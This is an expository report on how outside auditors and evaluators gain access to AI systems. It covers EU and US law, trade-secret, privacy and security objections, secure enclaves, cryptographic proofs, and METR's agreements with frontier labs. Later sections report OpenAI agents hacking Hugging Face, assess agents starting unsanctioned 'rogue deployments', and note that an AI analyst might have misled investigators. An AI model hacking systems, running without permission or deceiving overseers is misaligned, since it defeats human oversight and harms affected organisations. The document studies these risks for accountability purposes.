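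If the employer in the recruitment case were a city council, a campaign group could ask for its impact assessment, its contract with the vendor and any test results it held. The council might withhold some of this as commercially confidential. The group could not make the same request to a private employer or the vendor, and it might also be unable to get documents that the vendor had never given to the council.

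A rejected applicant has a different right under the GDPR, whoever the employer is. She can ask the employer for a copy of her personal data, which should include her score if the employer kept it. Her score alone would not show whether the tool treats women unequally. A campaign group could start to compare results if many applicants pooled them, but people who feel unfairly treated are more likely to volunteer, so the comparison could mislead. She cannot demand the documents herself, but she can complain to the market surveillance authority, which has the power to demand them.

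Article 40 of the Digital Services Act also gives researchers rights to data from the largest online platforms. Approved researchers can request internal data to study certain risks, and platforms must let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The New York University researchers whose accounts Facebook disabled in 2021 had no comparable right. Researchers who want to study a hiring tool still have no equivalent.

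### Proposals in the United States

Congress is considering several bills on advanced AI, none of which was law in early December 2026. Two of them would change what the government can see, as Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes:

- **The FRONTIER Act** would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. It would not set binding federal safety standards.
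- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would do the same and also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Neither would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue alongside them. DLA Piper also cites the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, as a sign that federal lawmakers are considering independent audits. A California proposal would place auditors inside the companies, whereas the SAFE AI Act would place government staff there.

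An evaluator who works inside a company can see records as staff write them and would know whom to ask about a missing document. An annual auditor in Illinois might receive a tidy risk file months after a release, while a resident evaluator could have been present when an engineer first raised the problem. The drawback is the risk of "cultural capture" that Lilian Edwards warned about. Rotating evaluators would reduce that risk, but each new one would need time to learn where the company keeps its records.

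## Reasons for refusing access and the safeguards that answer them

Most private auditors have no legal right to a company's files and depend on its consent. Companies have five main reasons to refuse: trade secrets, personal data, security, the risk of lawsuits and, in the United States, freedom of speech. Any of these can be sincere or an excuse for hiding a bad test result, and an auditor can often find out which by offering a safeguard that deals with the stated worry. For example, if the vendor of the CV-ranking tool won't email its scoring rules because they might leak, it has much less reason to refuse to show them on a computer in its own office.

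### Trade secrets

A vendor's scoring rules are valuable because its rivals don't have them. An auditor who reads the rules could pass them on or reuse them, so the vendor concludes that it would lose money by showing them, even if its tool treats everyone fairly.

Protecting trade secrets is a serious reason for a small software company to refuse access. Its instructions to the model might fit on one page but have taken a year of trial and error to write, and a rival could copy them in an afternoon. Disclosure could also end the company's legal protection, because the EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information only if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

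Publishing the rules would end their secrecy, but showing them to an auditor who has a duty of confidentiality would not. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the same principle in the Act, under which more sensitive information goes to fewer people, who must keep it confidential.

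Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. The July 2026 amendment left the article unchanged but added that the AI Office, in its own cases, may disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement, so a company cannot use secrecy to block a case against it.

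An auditor working for the employer probably doesn't count as someone involved in applying the Act, so the vendor would need a confidentiality agreement with her. The agreement should let her report a breach of the law to the authorities, or it would protect misconduct as well as secrets.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct the Act's transparency duties by treating a system's basic functions as proprietary. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on who decides whether such a claim succeeds.

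A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it gave her information suggesting her credit was very good and said trade secrets prevented it from telling her more. The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

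A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. The Court also held that a country cannot exclude access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law generally did.

The ruling gives auditors no right of access, because it concerns a person's request under the GDPR for information about an automated decision. It could still produce useful evidence. If the employer had to tell a rejected applicant that the tool would have shortlisted her without her career gap, she would learn about the fault without seeing any code. The employer could object that its recruiters make the final decisions. That objection would be weak if they almost always followed the ranking, because the Court held in an earlier case, SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be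 an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

Trade agreements can restrict what governments demand. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, prohibits each government from requiring access to source code owned by a company from another member country as a condition of selling its software. Regulators and courts can still demand the code for a specific investigation or proceeding if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. A Canadian regulator could probably obtain an American vendor's code after a complaint, but a law that made every vendor deposit its code before a sale might breach the agreement. Such clauses do not cover test reports or minutes, and they bind governments, so an employer can still ask for code in a contract.

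A confidentiality agreement works less well when one auditor serves rival vendors, because she can't forget what she has read. Suppose she learns that one vendor stopped its hiring tool from penalizing career gaps by ignoring the dates of people's experience, and then finds the same penalty in a competitor's tool. She can report the fault, but recommending the fix might give away the first vendor's work. An audit firm can assign separate teams to rivals and make staff wait before they move from one client to the other. This is hard in a small field, because a firm with four people who understand hiring tools can't form two teams of three.

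### Personal data

A fairness auditor needs to know which applicants belong to which group. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity and health, so an employer may say that it cannot lawfully share this information with the auditor. Applicants also sent their CVs only to get a job, and nobody can undo a leak of their medical history.

The main test in the recruitment case, which compares men with women, is still possible. The GDPR has stricter rules for "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but a person's sex is not one of them. The employer therefore needs no special exception for this test, though it still needs a legal basis and must share no more than necessary. It would need an exception to check how the tool treats disabled applicants or ethnic minorities.

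The European Union's July 2026 amendment broadened that exception. The AI Act had let only providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, so the employer can now use it. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Commission wanted to allow such processing whenever it was necessary, but lawmakers restored the test of strict necessity. The extension does not require the employer to look for bias.

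The conditions affect what an auditor can do:

| Condition in Article 4a | Effect on an audit |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough | The employer has to explain why it cannot use invented CVs |
| The data have strong security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes | The auditor should not expect to see names |
| No "other parties" may receive or access the data | An outside auditor may be unable to see individual records |
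| The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | A later auditor may be unable to repeat the test |
| The company records why it strictly needed the data | The auditor can ask for this record |

The ban on access by "other parties" complicates outside audits. An audit firm that handled the data on the employer's instructions might not count as another party, but the article leaves this unclear. Taking those instructions would also make the firm less independent.

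The safer solution is for the auditor to write the analysis and the employer to run it. She would receive only a table showing the number of applicants and the shortlisting rate for each group. Medical researchers already work similarly. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes MedPerf, a platform that tests medical AI on patient data that never leaves the institution holding it.

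The employer could remove awkward records before running the analysis, so the auditor should check the totals against other sources. If the vendor billed the employer for 10,000 rankings and the table covers 9,400 applicants, the auditor should ask about the other 600. Small groups are harder to deal with because their figures can reveal individual results. If only two disabled people applied for a post, each could work out from a shortlisting rate of 50% whether the other was shortlisted. The employer can avoid this by combining the figures for several posts, but the auditor might then miss a problem with one of them.

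### Security and export rules

A thief who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. A detailed account of a company's defences would help an attacker get past them. Every extra person or computer with access gives attackers another possible way in, and a developer may decide that an audit isn't worth the risk.

The risk of a leak rises quickly as more auditors hold copies. If 20 auditors each kept security documents on a laptop, and each laptop had an independent 1% chance of being hacked in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. This risk is a strong reason not to send the most capable models' weights to audit firms, but a weak reason to withhold weights that anyone can download or the minutes of a meeting about bias.

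Auditors rarely need their own copy. Trask and colleagues know of no external evaluator that has received a frontier model's unprotected weights in order to keep its test questions secret. Access to such weights tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. Gomez and colleagues write that in-house auditors reduce the security risk but raise more concern about independence. They suggest combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists, so that the company can show its most sensitive material to fewer people.

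An auditor can read security documents on the company's premises and publicly report a serious weakness without explaining how to exploit it. The company can also ask her to delay publication until it has fixed the weakness, but the agreement needs a deadline, or the delay could become permanent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier developers, so companies and outsiders are at least discussing such terms.

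Export rules can prevent a company from showing documents to an auditor it trusts. Under US law, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident or has certain other protected status. The company may therefore need a licence even if the document never leaves the room. An American developer can avoid the problem by choosing American auditors, but this would not help a European regulator that wants its own experts to see the material. The auditor should ask which documents the rules cover, because a company that has not classified its files may withhold far more than the rules require.

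### Lawsuits and legal privilege

A candid risk record describes where a product fails, and people who sue the company may be able to obtain it through the courts. A rejected applicant's lawyer would want the report of the vendor's January 2028 test, in which the tool rejected suitable women more often than suitable men. A competitor that never tested for bias would have no such report to hand over, so the vendor could feel punished for testing.

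Companies therefore often ask lawyers to direct sensitive reviews. Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court if they were made to obtain legal advice. US law also gives some protection to work product, which means documents that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Suppose the vendor's lawyer had asked the engineer to investigate the career gaps and report only to him. The vendor could then withhold her report from the auditor, who might receive only its date and title.

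Even a vendor that wanted to help might hesitate to show privileged communications to an outside auditor, because doing so usually waives the privilege and a court could then order the vendor to give them to an opponent too. Work-product protection is harder to lose this way. In 2010 a US appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not lost it by showing documents to its financial auditor, Deloitte, because Deloitte was not its adversary.

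Privilege covers communications but not the facts in them. The vendor cannot make its ranking logs or its 4,000 test CVs privileged by sending copies to a lawyer, so an auditor with access to them could repeat the engineer's analysis. The vendor would also struggle to argue that a test report was purely for legal advice when Annex IV requires the vendor to keep it.

Sending work through lawyers does not always protect it from disclosure either. After a data breach at the US bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. A court ordered the bank to hand over the report in 2020, because the bank would have needed a similar one even without a lawsuit. The vendor can avoid this kind of dispute by keeping an ordinary engineering report on what happened, which the auditor can read, and putting the discussion of liability in a separate legal memo, which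 she doesn't need.

The remaining reason for refusal is the vendor's fear that honest engineering reports will help people sue it. A safe harbour, which protects people from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions, could reduce that fear. US credit law has one for lenders that voluntarily test themselves for discrimination. The results are privileged if the lender takes appropriate action to correct any likely violation. The privilege covers tests that create new data, such as sending invented customers to a branch, but not analysis of existing loan files.

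If the vendor fixed the career-gap penalty, a similar rule for hiring tools might protect the vendor's test on invented CVs, but not the employer's records of real applicants. The rule would encourage testing but disadvantage the rejected woman, who could not use the results in court. The protection must therefore depend on a real correction, which someone independent would have to check.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a different safe harbour, for people who carry out safety research and audits in good faith. The protection would depend on following established best practices, and they want it to leave no gap in liability. It would help a researcher who fears a lawsuit for testing a system, but not a company worried about its own emails.

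### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people, including companies, express views. In an impact assessment, a company writes down how its product might harm people. Companies have argued that a law requiring one therefore compels speech, and that the government needs an especially strong justification for it.

A version of this argument succeeded in NetChoice v. Bonta. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to assess whether features children were likely to use could expose them to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued. In August 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment and kept it on hold.

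The state pointed out that the assessments would be confidential, but the court did not accept that this took them outside the First Amendment. Confidentiality therefore does not answer this objection, though it usually answers a trade-secret one. However, the court mainly objected to making companies judge whether content might harm children, which it thought would push them to censor lawful speech. It suggested that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. Assessing whether a hiring tool rejects suitable women has much less to do with censorship.

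In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled in X Corp. v. Bonta that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. US courts apply a more lenient test when the government requires a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own goods or services. A law that required an employer to publish its shortlisting rates for men and women would therefore be easier to defend than one that required it to explain whether its hiring was fair.

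In December 2025 xAI challenged a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. Like the two Ninth Circuit rulings, this was an early decision about whether to suspend a law, so it does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

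The First Amendment restricts the government, not private customers. If an employer's contract requires a vendor to assess its tool for bias, the vendor cannot refuse by calling the requirement compelled speech.

### Rooms, teams and redactions

Most of these objections concern where information might end up. Companies and auditors can control that in several ways, but each safeguard makes some questions harder or impossible to answer:

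| Safeguard | What it protects | Audit questions it cannot serve |
|---|---|---|
| On-site reading room | Documents, against copying | Those that need the auditor's own software or a large analysis of data |
| Clean team | One client's secrets, against use for its rivals | Those that need the excluded auditors to check the details |
| Tiered access | The most sensitive material, by showing it to very few people | Those that depend on comparing material from different tiers, unless one person can see both |
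| Agreed redaction | Particular names, figures or methods | Those whose answer is in the redacted text |
| Secure enclave | The model from the auditor, and the test questions from the developer | Who knew about a fault, and why they released the system |
| Cryptographic proof | The model's weights | Whether the developer chose good training data or a sensible test |

In a reading room, the company puts the documents on a computer with no internet connection. The auditors leave their phones outside, read the documents and take notes, and the company checks the notes for secrets before the notes leave the building. At 40 pages an hour, one auditor would need 75 hours to read 3,000 pages. Checking the notes shows the company what the auditors are interested in. A neutral person could check them instead, removing secrets without telling the company what else the notes contain. The auditors should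 also leave with a list of the documents and a hash of each, so they can later prove which versions they read.

A clean team is a small group that sees confidential information and tells everyone else only its conclusions. Companies planning a merger use such teams to compare prices without revealing them to each other's sales staff. For an audit, the company and the audit firm would choose the members, who would sign a stricter confidentiality agreement and do no work for rivals for an agreed period. Their written findings would leave out the confidential details. The rest of the firm has to trust them, so the team needs at least two people who can check each other's work.

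Tiered access applies this idea to the whole file. All the auditors might see the vendor's policies and test reports, two of them might see the scoring rules, and nobody would get a copy of the weights, though one auditor could run tests on them. Gomez and colleagues also list limits on how long and how fast auditors can use the material. A limit of 200 files a day would make it hard to steal a whole archive. But an auditor would then need 50 days to go through the logs of 10,000 applications, so the limit should not apply to analysis run on the company's own computers.

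In agreed redaction, the company and the auditor first decide what the company may remove, such as passwords and customers' names. The company marks every removal with a reason, and a person both sides trust compares a random sample with the originals. If this person checks 30 of 200 redactions and finds them all justified, as many as 17 of the 200 could still be improper, at 95% confidence. If the auditor thinks a particular redaction hides a test result, she should ask this person to check that one too.

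Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. For example, an AI system could search the vendor's emails for discussions of career gaps and report only the dates and the number of people involved. To prevent the vendor from shaping the summary, the auditor would need to choose the system and its instructions, and test it on emails whose contents she already knew.

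### Secure enclaves

Auditors may also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees the questions can train its model on them. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

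A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts what is in its memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The developer and the auditor can both put secrets into it and get back only the results they agreed on. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The auditor prepares her questions and the code that scores the answers.
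2. One of them rents a computer with an enclave from a cloud provider. This party can switch the enclave off, but has no other special control over it.
3. The enclave produces a hash of the software it is running, which the chip signs with a secret key. Both parties check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect. This is called remote attestation.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the questions to write it with.
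5. They upload the real material through encrypted connections. Nothing runs until both have approved the code.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The comparison in step 3 is useful only if the parties know what the software does, so anyone can rebuild most of it from public source code and check that the hash is the same. The parties can hide parts of their own code from each other, as long as those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out of the enclave.

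An enclave would have prevented the swapped responses in the manipulation experiment by Goyal and colleagues, because the agreed code inside it sends each question to the model and records the answer.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this purpose, tested an early version in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call, and only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was computing time.

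The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it, but it did not show that either would trust the method with something valuable. The outside researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer would not accept for an unreleased model. The team also warned that in larger clusters of enclaves, the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model.

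Google went further in August 2026, when *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of a proprietary Gemini model on confidential questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute supplied one set of questions, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, supplied the other. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, ran the test with the MLCommons questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

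This pilot improved on the 2024 trial because both sides had something to lose. But it used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, and the evaluators still had to trust the chip manufacturers not to help Google. An enclave's protection fails if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against a user, and Google owned both the cloud and the model. An independent cloud provider would have made the arrangement stronger.

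The result also applies only to the model in the enclave. The vendor of the CV-ranking tool could upload version 3.3 while its customers were still using version 3.2. If the live tool also ran in an enclave, the auditor could compare the two hashes. She would need to confirm that she was connected to a service inside an enclave, and *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how remote attestation makes this possible.

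A sealed enclave is also hard to use if the vendor's tool sends CVs to another company's model over the internet. The enclave blocks that connection, so the model's developer would have to put its weights in the enclave as well. A small vendor is unlikely to persuade the developer to do so.

Some tests need more than questions and answers. Trask and colleagues mention tests that examine a model's activations or change them to see how its behaviour changes. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave software, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that would allow both kinds of test inside an enclave while restricting what data could leave. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also agreed to research confidential evaluations with OpenMined. More flexible tests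 carry a greater risk of leaks, because an auditor who could export enough activations might learn a lot about the model.

### Cryptographic proofs about a model

A hash of the weights, published in advance, commits the developer to one version of a model. A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting the developer prove a statement about the hidden weights without revealing them. In the recruitment case, the vendor could use one as follows, if it had its own model:

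1. The vendor publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, similar to a hash.
2. The auditor sends a CV.
3. The vendor runs the model and returns a score, along with a proof that this model gives this score to this CV.
4. The auditor checks the proof on her own computer. If the vendor had used a different model or a different CV, the check would almost certainly fail.

Unlike an enclave, a proof doesn't require the auditor to trust a chip manufacturer. But the vendor sees her CVs unless the two sides add further protection, and producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. If each proof took 15 minutes, proving 4,000 CV scores one after another would take almost six weeks. The auditor could instead ask for proofs of 100 scores chosen at random, provided the vendor had committed to all 4,000 scores before learning which ones she would pick.

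*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could eventually confirm that a test ran on the right model without revealing the model. The hardware could also show that a developer ran particular automated tests at regular intervals during training, which would be useful evidence that the developer did not write its safety records afterwards.

An auditor would still have to decide whether those tests were any good. A proof could show that the vendor's tool gave men and women equal average scores on a particular set of CVs, but not that the CVs resembled those of the employer's applicants or that the vendor had disclosed its results on other sets.

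## Access by agreement at frontier AI companies

In 2026, most outside assessors at frontier AI companies negotiated access with each company. A reading room or secure enclave is useful only once the company has agreed to give an assessor access.

The best-documented agreements involve METR, the non-profit that reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning tests. Under these agreements, METR answered questions about risks and incidents instead of checking a company against stated criteria, so its work was not auditing in the strict sense. But any auditor who depends on a company's consent has to negotiate the same terms.

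### What an agreement settles

Suppose the vendor of the CV-ranking tool invites an outside assessor. Before she starts, the two sides need to agree on scope, materials, duration, staff interviews, payment, redaction and the right to publish.

The scope of an assessment can determine its result. If it covers only version 3.3 of the tool, the assessor will report a two-point difference between suitable men and women, but not the ten-point difference the vendor found in version 3.2 or whether earlier versions had the same fault.

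The materials companies share vary widely between agreements. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models and versions with fewer safeguards. It has also shown some testers the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. For a 2025 review of a report on sabotage risks, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft internal review of it. An internal review is especially useful to an outsider because it shows which weaknesses the company already knew about.

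The length of an assessment limits how far the assessor can follow up. In two days she could read the vendor's test reports, but she might not have time to rerun a test, notice a discrepancy and obtain the missing data. The agreement should also name the staff she can interview, because the engineer who found the career-gap problem knows more about it than the head of communications.

An agreement need not involve a fee. METR relies on donations and by policy takes no payment for these assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. This removes the pressure a fee would create, but METR still faces pressure because a company can decline to invite it again.

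A right to redact lets a company remove passages from an assessor's report, and a separate right to veto publication lets it stop the whole report. The assessor needs the right to tell readers when the company has used either power. Otherwise, the vendor of a shortlisting tool could delete the shortlisting rates for men and women, leave in a sentence about the tool's 92% accuracy, and give readers no sign that anything was missing.

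In return for access, assessors promise to protect the information they see. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a few of its own staff may know about.

### Two engagements compared

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

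The other engagement followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They published the results as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Term | Frontier Risk Report | Investigation at OpenAI |
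|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks from AI agents inside four companies, 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Seven agreed questions about one incident, 26 June to 13 July 2026 |
| Materials | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about capabilities, internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress | Over 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought |
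| Duration | A one-month assessment window, with publication on 19 May | Six days on site over three visits, with publication on 26 August |
| Staff | Staff at each company helped METR work out the process | Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth |
| Payment | None, under METR's standard policy | None, but about $400,000 of free API credits, which pay for use of OpenAI's models |
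| Redaction | Each company could remove or anonymise its non-public information | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Publication | No company could veto the public report, but each could withdraw unannounced before approving the use of its information | METR could describe the scope and terms, and OpenAI commented on drafts |

The Frontier Risk Report covered a broader subject than the OpenAI investigation and gave companies less control over publication. The OpenAI investigation was faster and examined the records of a single event in more depth.

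### What the four companies supplied and controlled

The companies gave METR access to their internal models and answered questionnaires. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions details of the models' architecture, which METR used to judge whether a model could carry out long reasoning without writing it down. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. An outsider could not have confirmed this by using the models, so METR had to either rely on the companies' statements or leave the point out.

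Documents would not have been enough for one part of the work, in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. An Anthropic employee had started this collaboration separately from the risk assessment.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which runs to more than 300 pages according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised it on the agreements. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response. This gave METR more independence than earlier agreements, which had required it to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval.

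The right to withdraw unannounced is harder to defend. Suppose five hiring-tool vendors joined a similar review, and one left after its private report showed that its tool ranked women too low. The public report would describe four tools without that fault, and readers would not know there had been a fifth. METR offered this exit to get companies to join an unprecedented pilot, but it means the published sample could be more favourable than the original one.

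METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. Some supporting details were removed without a note. The report's opening statement that no other important information was redacted therefore reflects METR's opinion of what mattered and does not show how much the companies removed.

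Nine weeks passed between the end of the assessment window and publication. The findings could become outdated in that time, because METR expected the risks to grow substantially in the coming months.

### How access grew at OpenAI

On 28 July 2026, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR set out what a full investigation of an AI incident would need. According to The Decoder, the list included running every model involved to see whether the behaviour recurred, getting complete transcripts or environments to reconstruct the incident, and interviewing staff. METR expected this could take weeks or months, but OpenAI initially offered two days.

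On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, which made them useful for studying the attack but poor for estimating how many agents took part. An auditor of a hiring tool who received only the job applications that led to complaints would have the same trouble estimating its error rate.

METR pointed out the gap, and OpenAI invited the team back for a third visit with 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which had also been in the first set. To test whether the new set was complete, METR drew 100 random messages from the separate record of what agents had sent and looked for the transcript in which each was written. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR could run this check only because OpenAI had supplied both the transcripts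 and the separate record of messages.

OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the team could analyse the data with its models, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, reading them all once would take about two hours and 40 minutes at the old limit and 16 minutes at the new one. On a two-day visit, the time saved could allow investigators to correct a badly worded search and run it again.

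Some limits remained throughout the investigation. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident and said was unavailable to its own researchers too. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on its staff to find and extract it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model also involved in the incident, did most of the analysis, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

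The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI also published its own report, which METR had not seen beforehand and did not vouch for.

Finally, OpenAI limited the evidence METR could publish. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

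### Who set the terms

Critics objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and could then take credit for an independent investigation. The company set the dates, supplied the data and could remove anything non-public, which included almost everything the investigators learned. Goyal and colleagues describe the work as the only external investigation of the incident, so nobody outside the company could fill the gaps.

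METR responds in part that access improved when it asked. OpenAI allowed two more visits, provided about four times as many transcripts and answered questions readily. Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already published. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. METR stated that it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

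It also admitted that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. METR had similarly admitted that in the Frontier Risk Report it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A reader of METR's summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

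Readers can still use a report written under this pressure if they allow for a likely bias in the company's favor. METR had reasons to be gentle, so its criticisms deserve more confidence than the absence of criticism elsewhere in the report. OpenAI supplied more data on request, which is good evidence that it cooperated in this case, but the next company could refuse without breaking the agreement.

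### Formal rights and actual redactions

A company's formal right to veto or redact a review does not reliably predict what it will remove. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither. But the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal.

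Two weeks later METR published a more ambitious study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and list important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers learned how much evidence was missing but could not check whether it supported the conclusions.

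Outside access still corrected the public record. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had publicly stated in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a speedup above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean a wider margin.

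The difference also mattered for a safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer would have needed to read both versions to make that case with much authority.

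### Published minimum terms

One remedy is for assessors to publish the minimum terms they will accept, so that negotiations with each company do not start from scratch. METR wants clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not explain what that means in practice. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes how its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the companies.

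The 2026 agreements suggest several terms that a minimum could include:

- The company has no veto and can redact only information in categories agreed in advance.
- The report states what kind of information the company removed and whether the conclusions depend on it.
- The report lists the material that the assessor asked for and did not get.
- If a company withdraws after the work has begun, the assessor may disclose that it did so.

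These terms would make reports easier to compare and harder to soften, but they would also delay or prevent some reports. If assessors had insisted on running every model involved in the Hugging Face incident, they would have had to wait until OpenAI could safely reactivate the main one. A company with something to hide might prefer an assessor with lower standards, so these minimum terms would work best if several organisations adopted them together.

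Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that publishing evidence should take priority over verification. She was one of the three investigators at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that the science of whether people could lose control of AI is still so young that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. If so, an assessor's verdict is worth less than evidence that other researchers can interpret for themselves. But companies are least willing to publish evidence that could help their rivals.

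### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has started to place outside evaluators among its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and required evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

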